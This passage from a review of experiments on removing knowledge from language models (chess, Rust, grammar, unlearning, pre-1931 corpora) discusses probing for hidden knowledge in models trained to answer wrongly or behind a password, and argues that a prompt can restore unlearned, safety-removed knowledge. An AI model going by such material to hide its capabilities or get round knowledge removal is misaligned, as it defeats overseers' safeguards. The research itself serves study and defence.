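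The formula failed elsewhere. Without fitted parameters, it was off by 0.26 to 0.80 logits on five skills, including closing a ring in a molecule's formula, passing in Othello when no move is possible, and making verbs agree with their subjects. It was off by 1.7 logits on a bracket-matching skill, which makes the prediction nearly useless. Fitting two parameters at each background loss reduced all six errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits, but a formula fitted to the results only describes them. The formula underestimated the damage for the three skills that never-taught models could not do at all. Those skills are most like a properly removed discipline, so the chess figures are a poor basis for forecasting what a model without linear algebra would lack.

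### Chess without a single check

Target thinning leaves the replies to check in the text, and a model might learn something just from reading them. Marosi and Antal therefore trained other models only on games without any checks, about 9% of all games. They showed these models new games up to the first check and looked at the next move.

The models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models. Picking at random would give 29%, and always choosing the move that is more common overall would give 41%. By this measure, models trained without any checks respond to check almost as well as models trained on millions of them.

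But the experimenters had a computer remove the illegal moves before this ranking, so the models did not have to apply the rule about check. When the same models could choose among all moves, they put only 45% to 52% of their probability on legal ones, compared with 85% to 91% for fully trained models. A related model, trained with the replies in its input but not among its targets, often failed to respond to check. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check.

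The models were still somewhat sensitive to the threat. Marosi and Antal collected pairs of boards on which a piece has the same two quiet moves, but one move answers the check on the first board and the other answers it on the second. A model that ranked the moves without using the board could never rank the right move higher on both. The models trained without checks did so in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models.

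They could have learned much of this from ordinary play, where a player may not move the king onto an attacked square or expose it by moving a piece that shields it. In thinned models, withholding the targets at positions where a move would expose the king cut the corpus support for answering check by 63%. Withholding random groups of positions cut it by 33% or 19%, depending on the group's size.

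These models had learned only part of the concept of check. They were good at identifying strong replies and somewhat able to identify dangerous squares, but they hadn't learned the rule that a player must answer an attack on the king before pursuing any other plan, whichever piece is attacking.

A further test suggests that examples of one kind did not teach the model the general rule "you must get out of check" either. Marosi and Antal trained the smallest of these models on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which no piece can block. Its probability of a legal move rose from 0.57 to 0.90 at new knight checks. Where blocking was the only legal answer, it fell from 0.39 to 0.35, the same drop as after training on ordinary moves. Training on blocks produced a large gain for blocks and none for knight checks. A beginner who understood the rule would apply it in both cases. The model has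 under 10 million parameters and the test used one run per kind of example, so a larger model might well do better. But the pattern fits Byrnes's worry about interlocking concepts, since the model learned the separate responses without the general rule.

It also complicates the closed-book test in a field-ablation experiment. The ablation would look as if it had failed if these models were scored on ranking, but the same models would look fairly ignorant if scored on legality. An experimenter could therefore support either conclusion by choosing which score to report.

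### Putting the data back

Marosi and Antal next returned the withheld targets at various points in training and counted the tokens a model needed to reach a fixed level of the skill. They divided this count by the number that a model of the same size needs from random weights. For the most advanced checkpoint of each chess run, the ratio was at most 0.10% to 0.78%. Counting the 50 warm-up steps before the return, which contained none of the withheld targets, raises the ratio to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

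A trained network might learn anything faster than an untrained one, in which case the small number of tokens it needed would have nothing to do with chess knowledge. To test this, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule of equal difficulty. They relabelled the correct replies to check using one fixed scramble of the move names, so that a given escape always appeared as the same wrong move. Starting from random weights, the model needed almost the same number of tokens to learn the true and scrambled rules, within a factor of 1.06. Starting from the trained checkpoints, it needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one. The trained checkpoints' advantage was therefore largely specific to the true rule, and the model must have had much of what it needed before it saw the first example.

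The training needed to learn a withheld skill also fell steeply as the models improved at everything else. A never-taught model's own score on the skill predicted almost nothing about how much training it would need. Among models that still scored near the floor, the score predicted which of two would learn faster 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The score of an ordinary model with the same background loss was a better predictor and ordered 85% of the pairs correctly. Two field-ablated models could therefore both score at chance on a closed-book test even though one would need far less training to learn the field.

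At 7 billion parameters, Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from the targets and returned them at six checkpoints in each of two runs. When the targets came back at any of the first three checkpoints, neither run reached the chosen level in the time allowed. From the fourth checkpoint, the two runs needed 15% and 22% of the tokens required to reach that level from scratch; from the fifth, 11% and 12%; and from the last, 1.8% and 1.1%. Starting from the last checkpoint, a scrambled list that assigned each country the wrong capital took 12 times as many tokens to learn as the true list, compared with only 1.3 times as many from scratch.

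That result is surprising because a city's name is arbitrary. The targets were missing, but the input still included sentences about Paris and France, and the model had presumably learned to associate the two.

Marosi and Antal came closer to removing a field when they removed the programming language Rust, because in this case they filtered out whole documents. They cut Rust to 3% of its normal share in the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. When the unfiltered text was returned, the filtered model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy. It closed three quarters of the gap with 3.4% and nine tenths with 13%.

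These percentages are somewhat favorable to the model because they exclude the 259,000 Rust tokens that the filter had let through. Including those tokens raises the figures to 28%, 13% and 18% of the Rust text that the twin had trained on.

Predicting terms is also easier than programming. On 212 small Rust tasks, 18% of the filtered model's programs compiled before the examples were returned and 37% after a further 500 million tokens, compared with 41% for the twin at that point. The share of programs that gave the right answers rose from 3.8% to 6.3%, compared with about 7.5% for the twin. Because even the twin rarely wrote correct programs, the experiment provides little evidence about competent programming.

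Twelve smaller models, with 20 to 300 million parameters, were each trained without any astronomy, Rust or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half of the gap using 1.9% to 7.5% of the subject's tokens that training from scratch would need, and that percentage showed no trend with model size. Only one closed three quarters of the gap before the experiment stopped. Recovering the first half of a subject seems to take little data, but how much the rest takes is unknown for these models.

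### Never taught and taught but lost

A model that never learned a skill can give answers as bad as those of a model that learned it and lost it. To compare the two, Marosi and Antal took chess models that had learned to respond to check and made them lose the skill, either by withdrawing the targets for a while or by unlearning. When the targets returned, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the other models needed to relearn it, though both started from the same probability of a legal move.

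The ratio ranged from 4 to 11 for closing rings in molecules and from 0.8 to 2.7 for verb agreement in web text. The verb agreement comparison is weaker because neither method had brought that skill down to the never-taught level. With a tenth of the chess targets returned, the never-taught models reached the required level in 5 of 13 cases, and the models that had lost the skill reached it in 51 of 52. About half of those 51 were already at that level when the targets were returned.

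Chess models whose training data kept 3% of the replies to check needed a quarter as much training once the examples were returned as models whose data kept none. A filter that lets through a few percent of a discipline may therefore leave a model that looks ignorant of it in a closed-book test but has a considerable head start in learning it. The Rust model's filter let some Rust through, so its quick recovery is weaker evidence than that of the models trained on no Rust at all.

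### Deleting one construction from a language

Linguists had earlier deleted examples from training text to test a claim about how children learn grammar. Children master sentence patterns they have hardly ever heard, and some linguists conclude that part of grammar must be innate. If a language model can learn a pattern without seeing any examples of it, the surrounding language must contain enough clues, at least for that kind of learner.

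In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues removed a wide range of constructions, one at a time, and tested whether models still preferred grammatical sentences to nearly identical ungrammatical ones. Both transformers (the design behind today's language models) and an older kind of network did surprisingly well. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which presents the same method, concludes that memorising training examples cannot fully explain this success.

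The best-known case is a phrase like "a beautiful five days", where "a" comes before a plural. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words and deleted them. To succeed on a test case, a model had to prefer the correct form to each of four corrupted versions, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus succeeded in about 70% of cases, and models trained without the known examples succeeded in 47%.

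Misra and Mahowald also replaced the phrases with ones in a made-up order, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on these learned them less well (37%) than the other models had learned the real construction without any examples. Those other models had learned it partly from more common related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single unit. When Misra and Mahowald deleted the related phrases too, the models assigned a lower probability to the unseen construction. Deleting an equal amount of other text did not have the same effect.

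*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) complicates these findings. It used up to 5.6 billion training tokens, over fifty times the scale of the earlier studies. With the larger corpora, deleting a construction reduced accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four constructions tested. One was the use of words like "anymore", which need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore"). With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on these fell from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. That 32-point loss was twice the 16-point loss with 68 million tokens, which resembles the widening deficit in chess. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the earlier models may have stayed modestly above chance because of leftover word combinations, without having inferred any rule. Their own evidence is limited to one run per condition and, for "anymore", only 100 test pairs.

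The result was different for facts. When the same group deleted the sentences that support a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points. That small drop is the net result of larger losses and gains. The model trained on Wikipedia knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The model trained on the filtered text missed 261 of those but got about 160 others right, partly because the deletions removed Warsaw as a tempting wrong answer to questions about other capitals. Removing a field could distort multiple-choice tests of it in the same way.

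Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the clues directly in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a particular prediction. For each of 15 constructions, they set aside the sentences that contain it and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. Retraining without those 60,000 lowered accuracy by a median of 12 points more than retraining without 60,000 similar sentences chosen at random, and the effect appeared for every construction. The influential sentences tended to share part of the construction's structure, and shared vocabulary explained little. Some of the largest drops were for constructions that the models had never learned well, so those drops deserve less weight.

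The effects are smaller at the scale of a child's experience. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly speech-like text without direct examples of four classic constructions. Even with 10 million words, transformers scored above chance on all four, but only barely on two (53% and 56%). Putting the examples back made no consistent difference, but this is weak evidence that such examples don't matter, because they had made up well under 1% of sentences.

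These experiments show that a model can sometimes rebuild a deleted pattern from related ones, though their results differ on how often. The same could happen with a discipline. A corpus without linear algebra still has simultaneous equations, tables of numbers and rotations of shapes, and a model might assemble some of the subject from these during pretraining. Deleting that related material too would make the ablation more thorough, but it would also remove knowledge the model needs to understand the textbook later.

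### Losing a rule while its examples remain

Filtering can also remove too much without anyone noticing. In *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026), a model with 11.5 million parameters learned from web text to use "she" after a girl's name. By step 925, it preferred "she" to "he" on 94% of test items such as "Sue cried because". By step 3,500 it scored near zero, although nobody had removed anything from the data. "He" is more common than "she" in the corpus as a whole, and the resulting general preference for "he" had overridden the rule. This change was not visible in the overall training loss. In a corpus of simple stories, where girls' names and "she" occur together far more often, models kept the rule in all nine runs.

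Li and Sreedhar infer that a filter could stop a model from learning a rare rule without removing any examples of it. In their account, whether the model learns the rule depends on how often the training text shows it overriding a competing pattern, and a filter aimed at something else might shift that balance. In a field-ablation experiment, the filter could therefore damage skills the model was supposed to keep. Suppose algebra textbooks contain much of a corpus's careful use of "if and only if". A model trained without them could still read the phrase elsewhere but come to treat it as a plain "if". It would then fail on the linear algebra textbook for reasons that have little to do with linear algebra.

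The experiments support this only indirectly. Li and Sreedhar tried to destroy the rule by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names, which turns evidence for the rule into evidence against it, rather than by removing some of its examples. Changing every instance destroyed the rule in every run, but changing 44%, which left the two kinds of evidence about equal, did not. In publicly available models, the collapse also became shallower with size and had vanished by 410 million parameters. A model large enough for research may be safe from this failure, though rarer rules might still be at risk.

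Li and Sreedhar's attempt to restore the rule is harder to reconcile with the chess results, where a skill came back within a few training steps. They added sentences linking girls' names to "she" to the web corpus, at up to three times the density that had sustained the rule in the stories, but the rule did not recover in any run that passed their checks. One difference is that a strong competitor to the pronoun rule stayed in the data throughout, whereas nothing in a chess game rewards ignoring a check. Li and Sreedhar also used different names in the added sentences and the test, so a model had to recover the general rule to pass.

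### Training on the missing material and reading it in a prompt

In all of these experiments, the missing material returns only through training, if at all, so a chess model that regains the skill has new weights. Field ablation tests what a model can do with a textbook while its weights stay fixed, and a model's ability to relearn a skill with little retraining doesn't show this.

Still, some of the quantities are small enough to make the question worth testing. The 7-billion-parameter model closed half of its Rust gap after training on 9.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. About 0.2% of that text, or some 21,000 tokens, was Rust. This is the length of a few textbook chapters and would fit in a single prompt for many current models, although Marosi and Antal's models can process only 2,048 tokens at a time.

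In chess, the weight change that restored the skill in one mid-sized model was 1.5% of the size of the model's weights. It worked just as well when the researchers simply added it to later checkpoints of the same run. The missing piece was small, and the rest of the network could already use it. These results don't show whether a prompt could have supplied the same piece.

The chess models trained with f = 0 would allow an easy first test. By the fifth check of a game, the model's context contains the previous four and the responses to them. If the model responds better to the fifth check than to the first, in positions of similar difficulty, it has learned something about check from context.

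## Removing knowledge after training

Filtering a subject out or withholding its examples means training a model from scratch, so researchers have tried these methods only on models far too weak to do research. Unlearning instead removes knowledge from a model that is already trained. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made models with 4 to 12 billion parameters forget an algorithm. They used about 3,000 short examples, 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm, and some 20,000 unrelated examples to protect the models' other skills. The original model then serves as the unablated twin for comparison, so no second model has to be trained.

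### How unlearning works

Ordinary training changes the weights so that the model predicts its training text better. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the text to be forgotten. Because this soon damages the rest of the model, most versions combine it with ordinary training on text to be kept. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write the quantity to be minimised as

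L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the weights and the two terms on the right are the prediction errors on the two kinds of text. The error on the forgotten text has no upper limit, so someone has to decide when to stop.

Representation misdirection targets the model's internal activations instead of its output. When the model reads about the unwanted subject, training pushes the activations in chosen layers towards a random direction, so later layers receive little usable information. On other text, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

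After unlearning, distillation trains a new network with random initial weights to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities. The new network receives nothing else from the old model, so it should not acquire knowledge that remains in the old model but never appears in its outputs.

Lee and colleagues showed why this might be necessary. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. A new network that had learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model. This is consistent with the 5- to 20-fold gap between never-taught and unlearned chess models.

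Full distillation takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights with noise and repairing the damage by distillation. More scrambling made the forgotten skill harder to relearn but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. Most of the saving is therefore in labelling, since the method needs labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

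Distillation may also cause a problem for field ablation. The new network copies the unlearned model's outputs on all kinds of text, including text on the removed subject, where they are uninformative by design. It could learn to produce uninformative outputs whenever it reads about linear algebra, even in a textbook in its context.

### Yang's proposal

In *Unlearning as Ablation* (August 2025), Robert Yang proposed using unlearning to test whether language models can generate scientific knowledge. An experimenter chooses a known result, such as a theorem or an algorithm, and lists its forget-closure, which includes every statement, proof, program and paraphrase that expresses the result, the lemmas that lead to it, the longer chains of inference that end in it, and other formulations that give the same answers. The experimenter then makes the model unlearn everything on the list.

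The experimenter then audits the model by asking about the result through paraphrases and indirect questions, examining the model's internal activity for traces of it, and checking whether a little retraining or a suggestive prompt brings it back. If the model passes, it receives a set of axioms and basic tools from outside the closure and has to derive the result. The experimenter checks a theorem with a proof assistant (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof) and an algorithm with hidden tests.

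Yang's worked example is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), which finds a pattern in a text. Suppose the pattern is *ababc* and the text is *abababc*. The first four letters match, but the fifth is *a* in the text and *c* in the pattern. The obvious method moves the pattern one place to the right and starts again from its first letter. KMP uses the fact that the four matched letters, *abab*, end in *ab*, which is also how the pattern begins. It moves the pattern two places, counts those two letters as matched and continues from the pattern's third letter, without going back to earlier letters in the text.

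To do this, the program first makes a table from the pattern. For each opening stretch of the pattern, the table gives the length of the longest shorter opening stretch that also appears at its end. For *ababc* the entries are 0, 0, 1, 2, 0. With a text of n letters and a pattern of m letters, the obvious method can need about n × m steps, while KMP needs a number proportional to n + m. If the text is a million *a*'s and the pattern is 999 *a*'s followed by a *b*, the obvious method makes about a billion comparisons and KMP makes about two million. A time limit can therefore separate the two methods automatically.

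Yang suggests that the model might find an efficient method by reasoning about prefix functions. But the prefix function is the table just described, and a model that retains it has most of the algorithm. A model that retains another fast way to search a text could also pass the hidden tests without inventing anything. The proposal is a position paper with no data, so it leaves open how an experimenter would decide which related knowledge to remove.

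### Twenty forgotten algorithms

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on three models and 20 algorithms, including KMP. They unlearned one algorithm at a time, targeting questions about the algorithm itself and not its full closure. Each model then got programming problems that only the missing algorithm, or a close variant, could solve within the time limit. The model could run code and had up to 20 rounds to correct itself, with 128 attempts for each level of help. The researchers also read the accepted programs to exclude any that had passed by luck.

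The models received either no hint, a general hint about the approach, or a step-by-step explanation in words. These are the success rates for KMP:

| Model | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Unlearned, general hint | Unlearned, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 100% | 0% | 15.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 93.8% | 0% | 0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 89.1% | 0% | 3.1% | 85.9% |

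Without hints, no model recovered nine of the algorithms, including KMP. The algorithms that at least one model recovered tended to be simpler. Feedback on failed attempts raised one model's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1% but didn't help it recover any additional algorithms.

The average scores over all 20 algorithms also give a rough recovery fraction, with the unlearned model as the ablated one and the original as its twin. The general hint closed 11% to 20% of the gap between them, depending on the model, and the step-by-step explanation closed 77% to 105%. One figure exceeds 100% because one unlearned model followed the explanations slightly better than its original did. The models could turn a described procedure into a program, which is the level of applying, but could seldom work out the procedure from a general idea.

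The scores without hints are harder to interpret because some successes may be recall. Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, was the least thoroughly removed. In the audit, 18% to 28% of answers still revealed it, and Gemma then "reinvented" it in 88% of attempts.

Some failures may be trained avoidance. Zhao and colleagues first trained the models to say they didn't know the algorithm, then rewarded only readable answers that disclosed nothing about it, as judged by another language model. Under the judge's instructions for Dijkstra's algorithm, a correct account of its central mechanism counts as disclosure even if the model presents it as a fresh derivation. The training therefore penalised what the experiment was meant to test. Zhao and colleagues kept the programming problems out of the unlearning data to reduce this risk, and the success with explanations shows that the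 models weren't just refusing the topic. But a model can implement an idea it is given and still avoid proposing it.

Other failures may have occurred because unlearning damaged the models more generally. Gemma's score on a mathematics contest fell from 82.2% to an average of 68.0% after unlearning, and to 45.6% after it unlearned one method for undoing a rearrangement of text. The two smaller models lost only three or four points on average, but they also failed on KMP.

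A further test shows that a model can fail even when its weights still hold all the knowledge. Zhao and colleagues left some models unchanged but blocked the tokens they would use to begin an algorithm's name. For an algorithm that splits a network in two by cutting the links with the lowest total weight, success fell from 69.5% to zero in one small model and from 93.0% to zero in another. For KMP, the first model barely changed, from 100% to 99.2%, so its complete failure after unlearning had some cause beyond the loss of the name. Blocking tokens also interferes with ordinary reasoning (for Dijkstra's algorithm the blocked tokens included the capital letters D, E and F), and accuracy on the mathematics contest fell by an average of six points.

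Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on a model's ability to reinvent an algorithm, because some of the old knowledge may remain. This holds only if the leftover knowledge raises the rate more than the avoidance and damage lower it. The models are small, and each result comes from a single unlearning run. The other half of Yang's plan, in which a model re-proves a forgotten theorem for a proof assistant, appears untested.

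### Looking for knowledge inside the model

A model's internal activity might distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge even if its answers can't. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, borrowed a method from criminal investigation in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

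The method records the model's internal activity at the last token of each answer as the model reads a multiple-choice question. Using questions the model is known to answer correctly, Dingeto calculated the average difference between the activity at the right answer and at the wrong ones. For a new question, the method picks the answer whose activity lies furthest in the direction of this difference and treats it as the one the model recognises. On questions the models did not know, the method found the right answer 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

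A model trained to give wrong answers still recognised the right one in 85% of cases, and a model that answered correctly only when given a password did so in 93%. But when Dingeto used representation misdirection to make a 9-billion-parameter model forget a subject, recognition fell from 85% to 39%, about the level for unknown questions (35%). Other groups' unlearned models gave similar results, though in one recognition fell only from 91% to about 50%.

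Removing one subject after training also weakened knowledge of others, as filtering had. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity, recognition fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

The test would have been useful for Zhao's models, since high recognition of facts about KMP would have shown that ignorance didn't cause the zeros. Low recognition is weaker evidence. Dingeto notes that the method can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and doesn't claim that the model could not relearn it. Misdirection also scrambles the activity that the method reads, so it could suppress the signal while leaving much of the knowledge in the weights. Lee and colleagues found that small models relearned quickly after misdirection. An experimenter should therefore use recognition to catch failed removals, not to prove that a removal succeeded.

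### The paradox of a complete closure

Suppose the removal worked perfectly. It would then matter what exactly the forget-closure contained, and Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, provide a formal way to examine this. Let K be the facts a model knows, R a set of rules of inference and U the facts that unlearning removes. Write Ω(K \ U, R) for everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

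k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

For example, a model that has unlearned that Wyatt is Camila's child can still deduce it if it retains the facts that Xavier is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. To prevent this, unlearning must also remove at least one of those two facts.

This definition makes Yang's test paradoxical. If the removal is complete, the target result doesn't follow from anything the model has left, so no reasoner could derive it. Deriving it would therefore show that the removal was incomplete. Yang's experimenter supplies axioms in the prompt, and these have to come from outside the closure. But Yang's definition puts every chain of inference that ends in the result inside the closure, including the axioms that start it.

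The closure therefore needs a boundary. KMP follows from loops, arrays and comparing letters, and nobody would remove those. One experimenter might remove only the algorithm, while another might also remove the prefix function, which would give the model a much harder problem. The test measures how far a model can get from the boundary to the target, so a report of success or failure means little unless it describes the boundary.

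Even a rule to remove as little as possible wouldn't settle which facts to remove. In an invented set of family relationships, Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the facts had 6 to 17 different minimal removal sets. Removing any one of these sets was enough to prevent the model from deducing the target fact, and every fact in the set had to be removed.

Present methods also struggle to remove a closure without taking much else. Wu and colleagues tried four methods on four models and found that, even for a single target fact, the methods either left it deducible or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, worked with larger models and 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels. They compared removing the facts alone, removing every supporting fact they could find, and removing a minimum cut, which is the least costly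 set of supporting facts that breaks every known chain to the target. Gradient ascent on a 31-billion-parameter model gave these scores, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Facts removed | Weakening of supporting chains | Nearby answers unchanged | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

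Removing all the supporting facts also destroyed the reasoning that a derivation would need, so a later failure to rediscover anything would not be evidence about the model's inventiveness. A 27-billion-parameter model given the same treatment kept 71% of its nearby answers and nearly all of its reasoning score, so the collapse was not inevitable. The minimum cut did much less harm but left more of the supporting chains usable.

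The cut also worked less well as the number of targets grew. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the average weakening of the chains fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search missed more of the added targets' chains. A discipline has many thousands of connected facts, so unlearning seems better suited to testing one theorem or algorithm than to removing linear algebra.

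### Giving the knowledge back in the prompt

One way to avoid the paradox is to remove the premises from the weights and return them in the context, as the field-ablation design does. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to argue at length that a prompt can undo unlearning this way. In its example, a model has learned that a tiger is a big, striped cat and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. A developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, but has to leave "big" and "striped" because the concept of a zebra depends on them. If a user then defines a tiger in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers again.

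The argument applies even to a model that never trained on the forbidden concept, so better unlearning can't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to keep a model from using certain knowledge also need to filter its inputs and outputs. The ability to rebuild a concept from a description is a weakness for safety, but it is the ability that field ablation tests for and measures with the recovery fraction.

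Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiment, and later results differ by how the knowledge was removed. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, could use a passage on the missing subject, which fits the argument, but unlearned models often can't. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) trained two models on facts about invented authors, made them unlearn some of the facts, and then asked about those facts with the answers supplied in the prompt. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the supplied answers. The smaller model's score fell by 15.5% to 100% of its original value.

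Representation misdirection, which had produced the clearest loss of recognition in Dingeto's test, was among the worst methods here. The two models scored 0.00 and 0.05 out of 1 even when given the answer, and one of them produced repeated nonsense words. Scrambled activity would explain the results in both tests, and the models that O'Brien and colleagues treated with circuit breaking had failed in the same way. A recovery fraction of zero from such a model would reflect the method of removal.

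Peng and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that penalises the unlearned model for answering differently from the original when the prompt contains the forgotten fact. Scores with the answer in the prompt rose to at least 0.95 for all three methods they fixed, including misdirection, while the models still mostly failed to answer from memory.

The repair suits a company that has to delete a customer's records but wants its model to use them when the customer supplies them. It suits field ablation much less well, because it trains the model on the removed material with that material in context. If an experimenter did the same with a linear algebra textbook, the model would have practised using the book before the test, learning from the original model, which knows linear algebra.

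## Models trained only on text from before a chosen date

The developers of a vintage model keep only text written before a chosen date, instead of removing a subject from modern text. A corpus that ends in 1930 has no programming textbooks, forum posts about programming, news reports on software companies or physics papers that mention a computer simulation in passing. It excludes every later discipline and its vocabulary, including new words such as "transistor" and new senses of old words such as "program". A filter aimed at computing would have to find each of those mentions.

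A model has to guess at a modern concept if its training text lacked the vocabulary for it. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on mostly British text from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". They value such answers for showing which ideas Victorian writers connected. The answer provides little evidence about learning from context, because nothing in the context explained what a computer is. It is also a poor answer by the standards of 1875, when a computer was a person who did calculations.

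### What else the date removes

Vintage corpora are small compared with the trillions of tokens used to train current models. Levine and colleagues trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, making about 2.6 passes through them. Experimenters also can't control the mixture of subjects. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library, and in Grigorian and Yaghoobian's collection 37% of the documents are parliamentary or legal and 1.6% are scientific.

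Most of this text also contains transcription errors, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages. Talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, has "Emerald Cit4" for "Emerald City". Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and compared them on 63 tests. A model trained on the output of conventional transcription software reached only 30% of the performance of one trained with the same amount of computation on text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems built on language models make fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of the date cutoff.

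The cutoff date also removes modern examples of reasoning. Web pages contain many worked solutions and step-by-step explanations, and developers further train their models on problems and answers that other models have written or checked. A vintage model must go without this material or get it from after its cutoff. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its responses and trained it towards the ones Claude preferred. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last stage used conversations between talkie and a larger Claude model. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that a modern judge inevitably shapes the model's behaviour, and an earlier, smaller talkie wrote in listicles after this training.

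The wording of a test also affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues took a common benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, dropped the questions that needed modern knowledge, and had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the rest in an older setting and style. "Baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. Removing the modern topics alone had barely changed either score. A vintage model that fails with a current linear algebra textbook may therefore be having trouble with the modern prose as well as the mathematics.

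### talkie and its modern twin

To measure these handicaps, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie. On average, talkie did worse than the second model. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. They suspect that bad transcription and the different mixture of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

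Calculating a recovery fraction from this pair would therefore misattribute the effects of bad scans to the missing field. Training the twin on web text with the same kinds of transcription error would remove part of the problem, but the two training sets would still differ in their mix of subjects and their prose.

The comparison also depends heavily on the scoring method. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. The first test compared the probability each model gave the right answer with the probabilities it gave several wrong ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie before its conversational training favoured the right answer 44% of the time, against 34% for its modern twin. But when it wrote its own answers, it got only 20% right, and the conversational version got 23%. GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model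 trained on modern text, scored 96%.

So talkie seems to have knowledge that it cannot put into an answer. Part of its lead over the twin may come from familiarity with the style, since Underwood and colleagues found that style can determine which of two long answers a model assigns a higher probability. Scoring probabilities alongside written answers would still help an experimenter with a weak field-ablated model, because a model that had learned something from the textbook could otherwise appear to have learned nothing.

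### Writing Python from examples

Levine and colleagues' experiment with Python, a programming language from 1991, is the closest thing to an open-book test on a vintage model. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that give a function's name and a description of what it should do. The model writes the function, and a program checks whether it works. Each prompt also included several other Python functions, chosen at random, as examples. This is the worked-examples condition of the full design, with no textbook to explain what the symbols mean.

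Levine and colleagues ran the test on pairs of vintage and modern models, with the same architecture within each pair and increasing amounts of training computation across pairs. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right. This rule is generous, since a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving the problem at least once.

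The vintage models improved slowly and steadily with scale but did far worse than the modern ones, which had seen code in pretraining. The modern models were not strong either, as the axis on Levine and colleagues' chart of the results goes only to 25%. Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the context.

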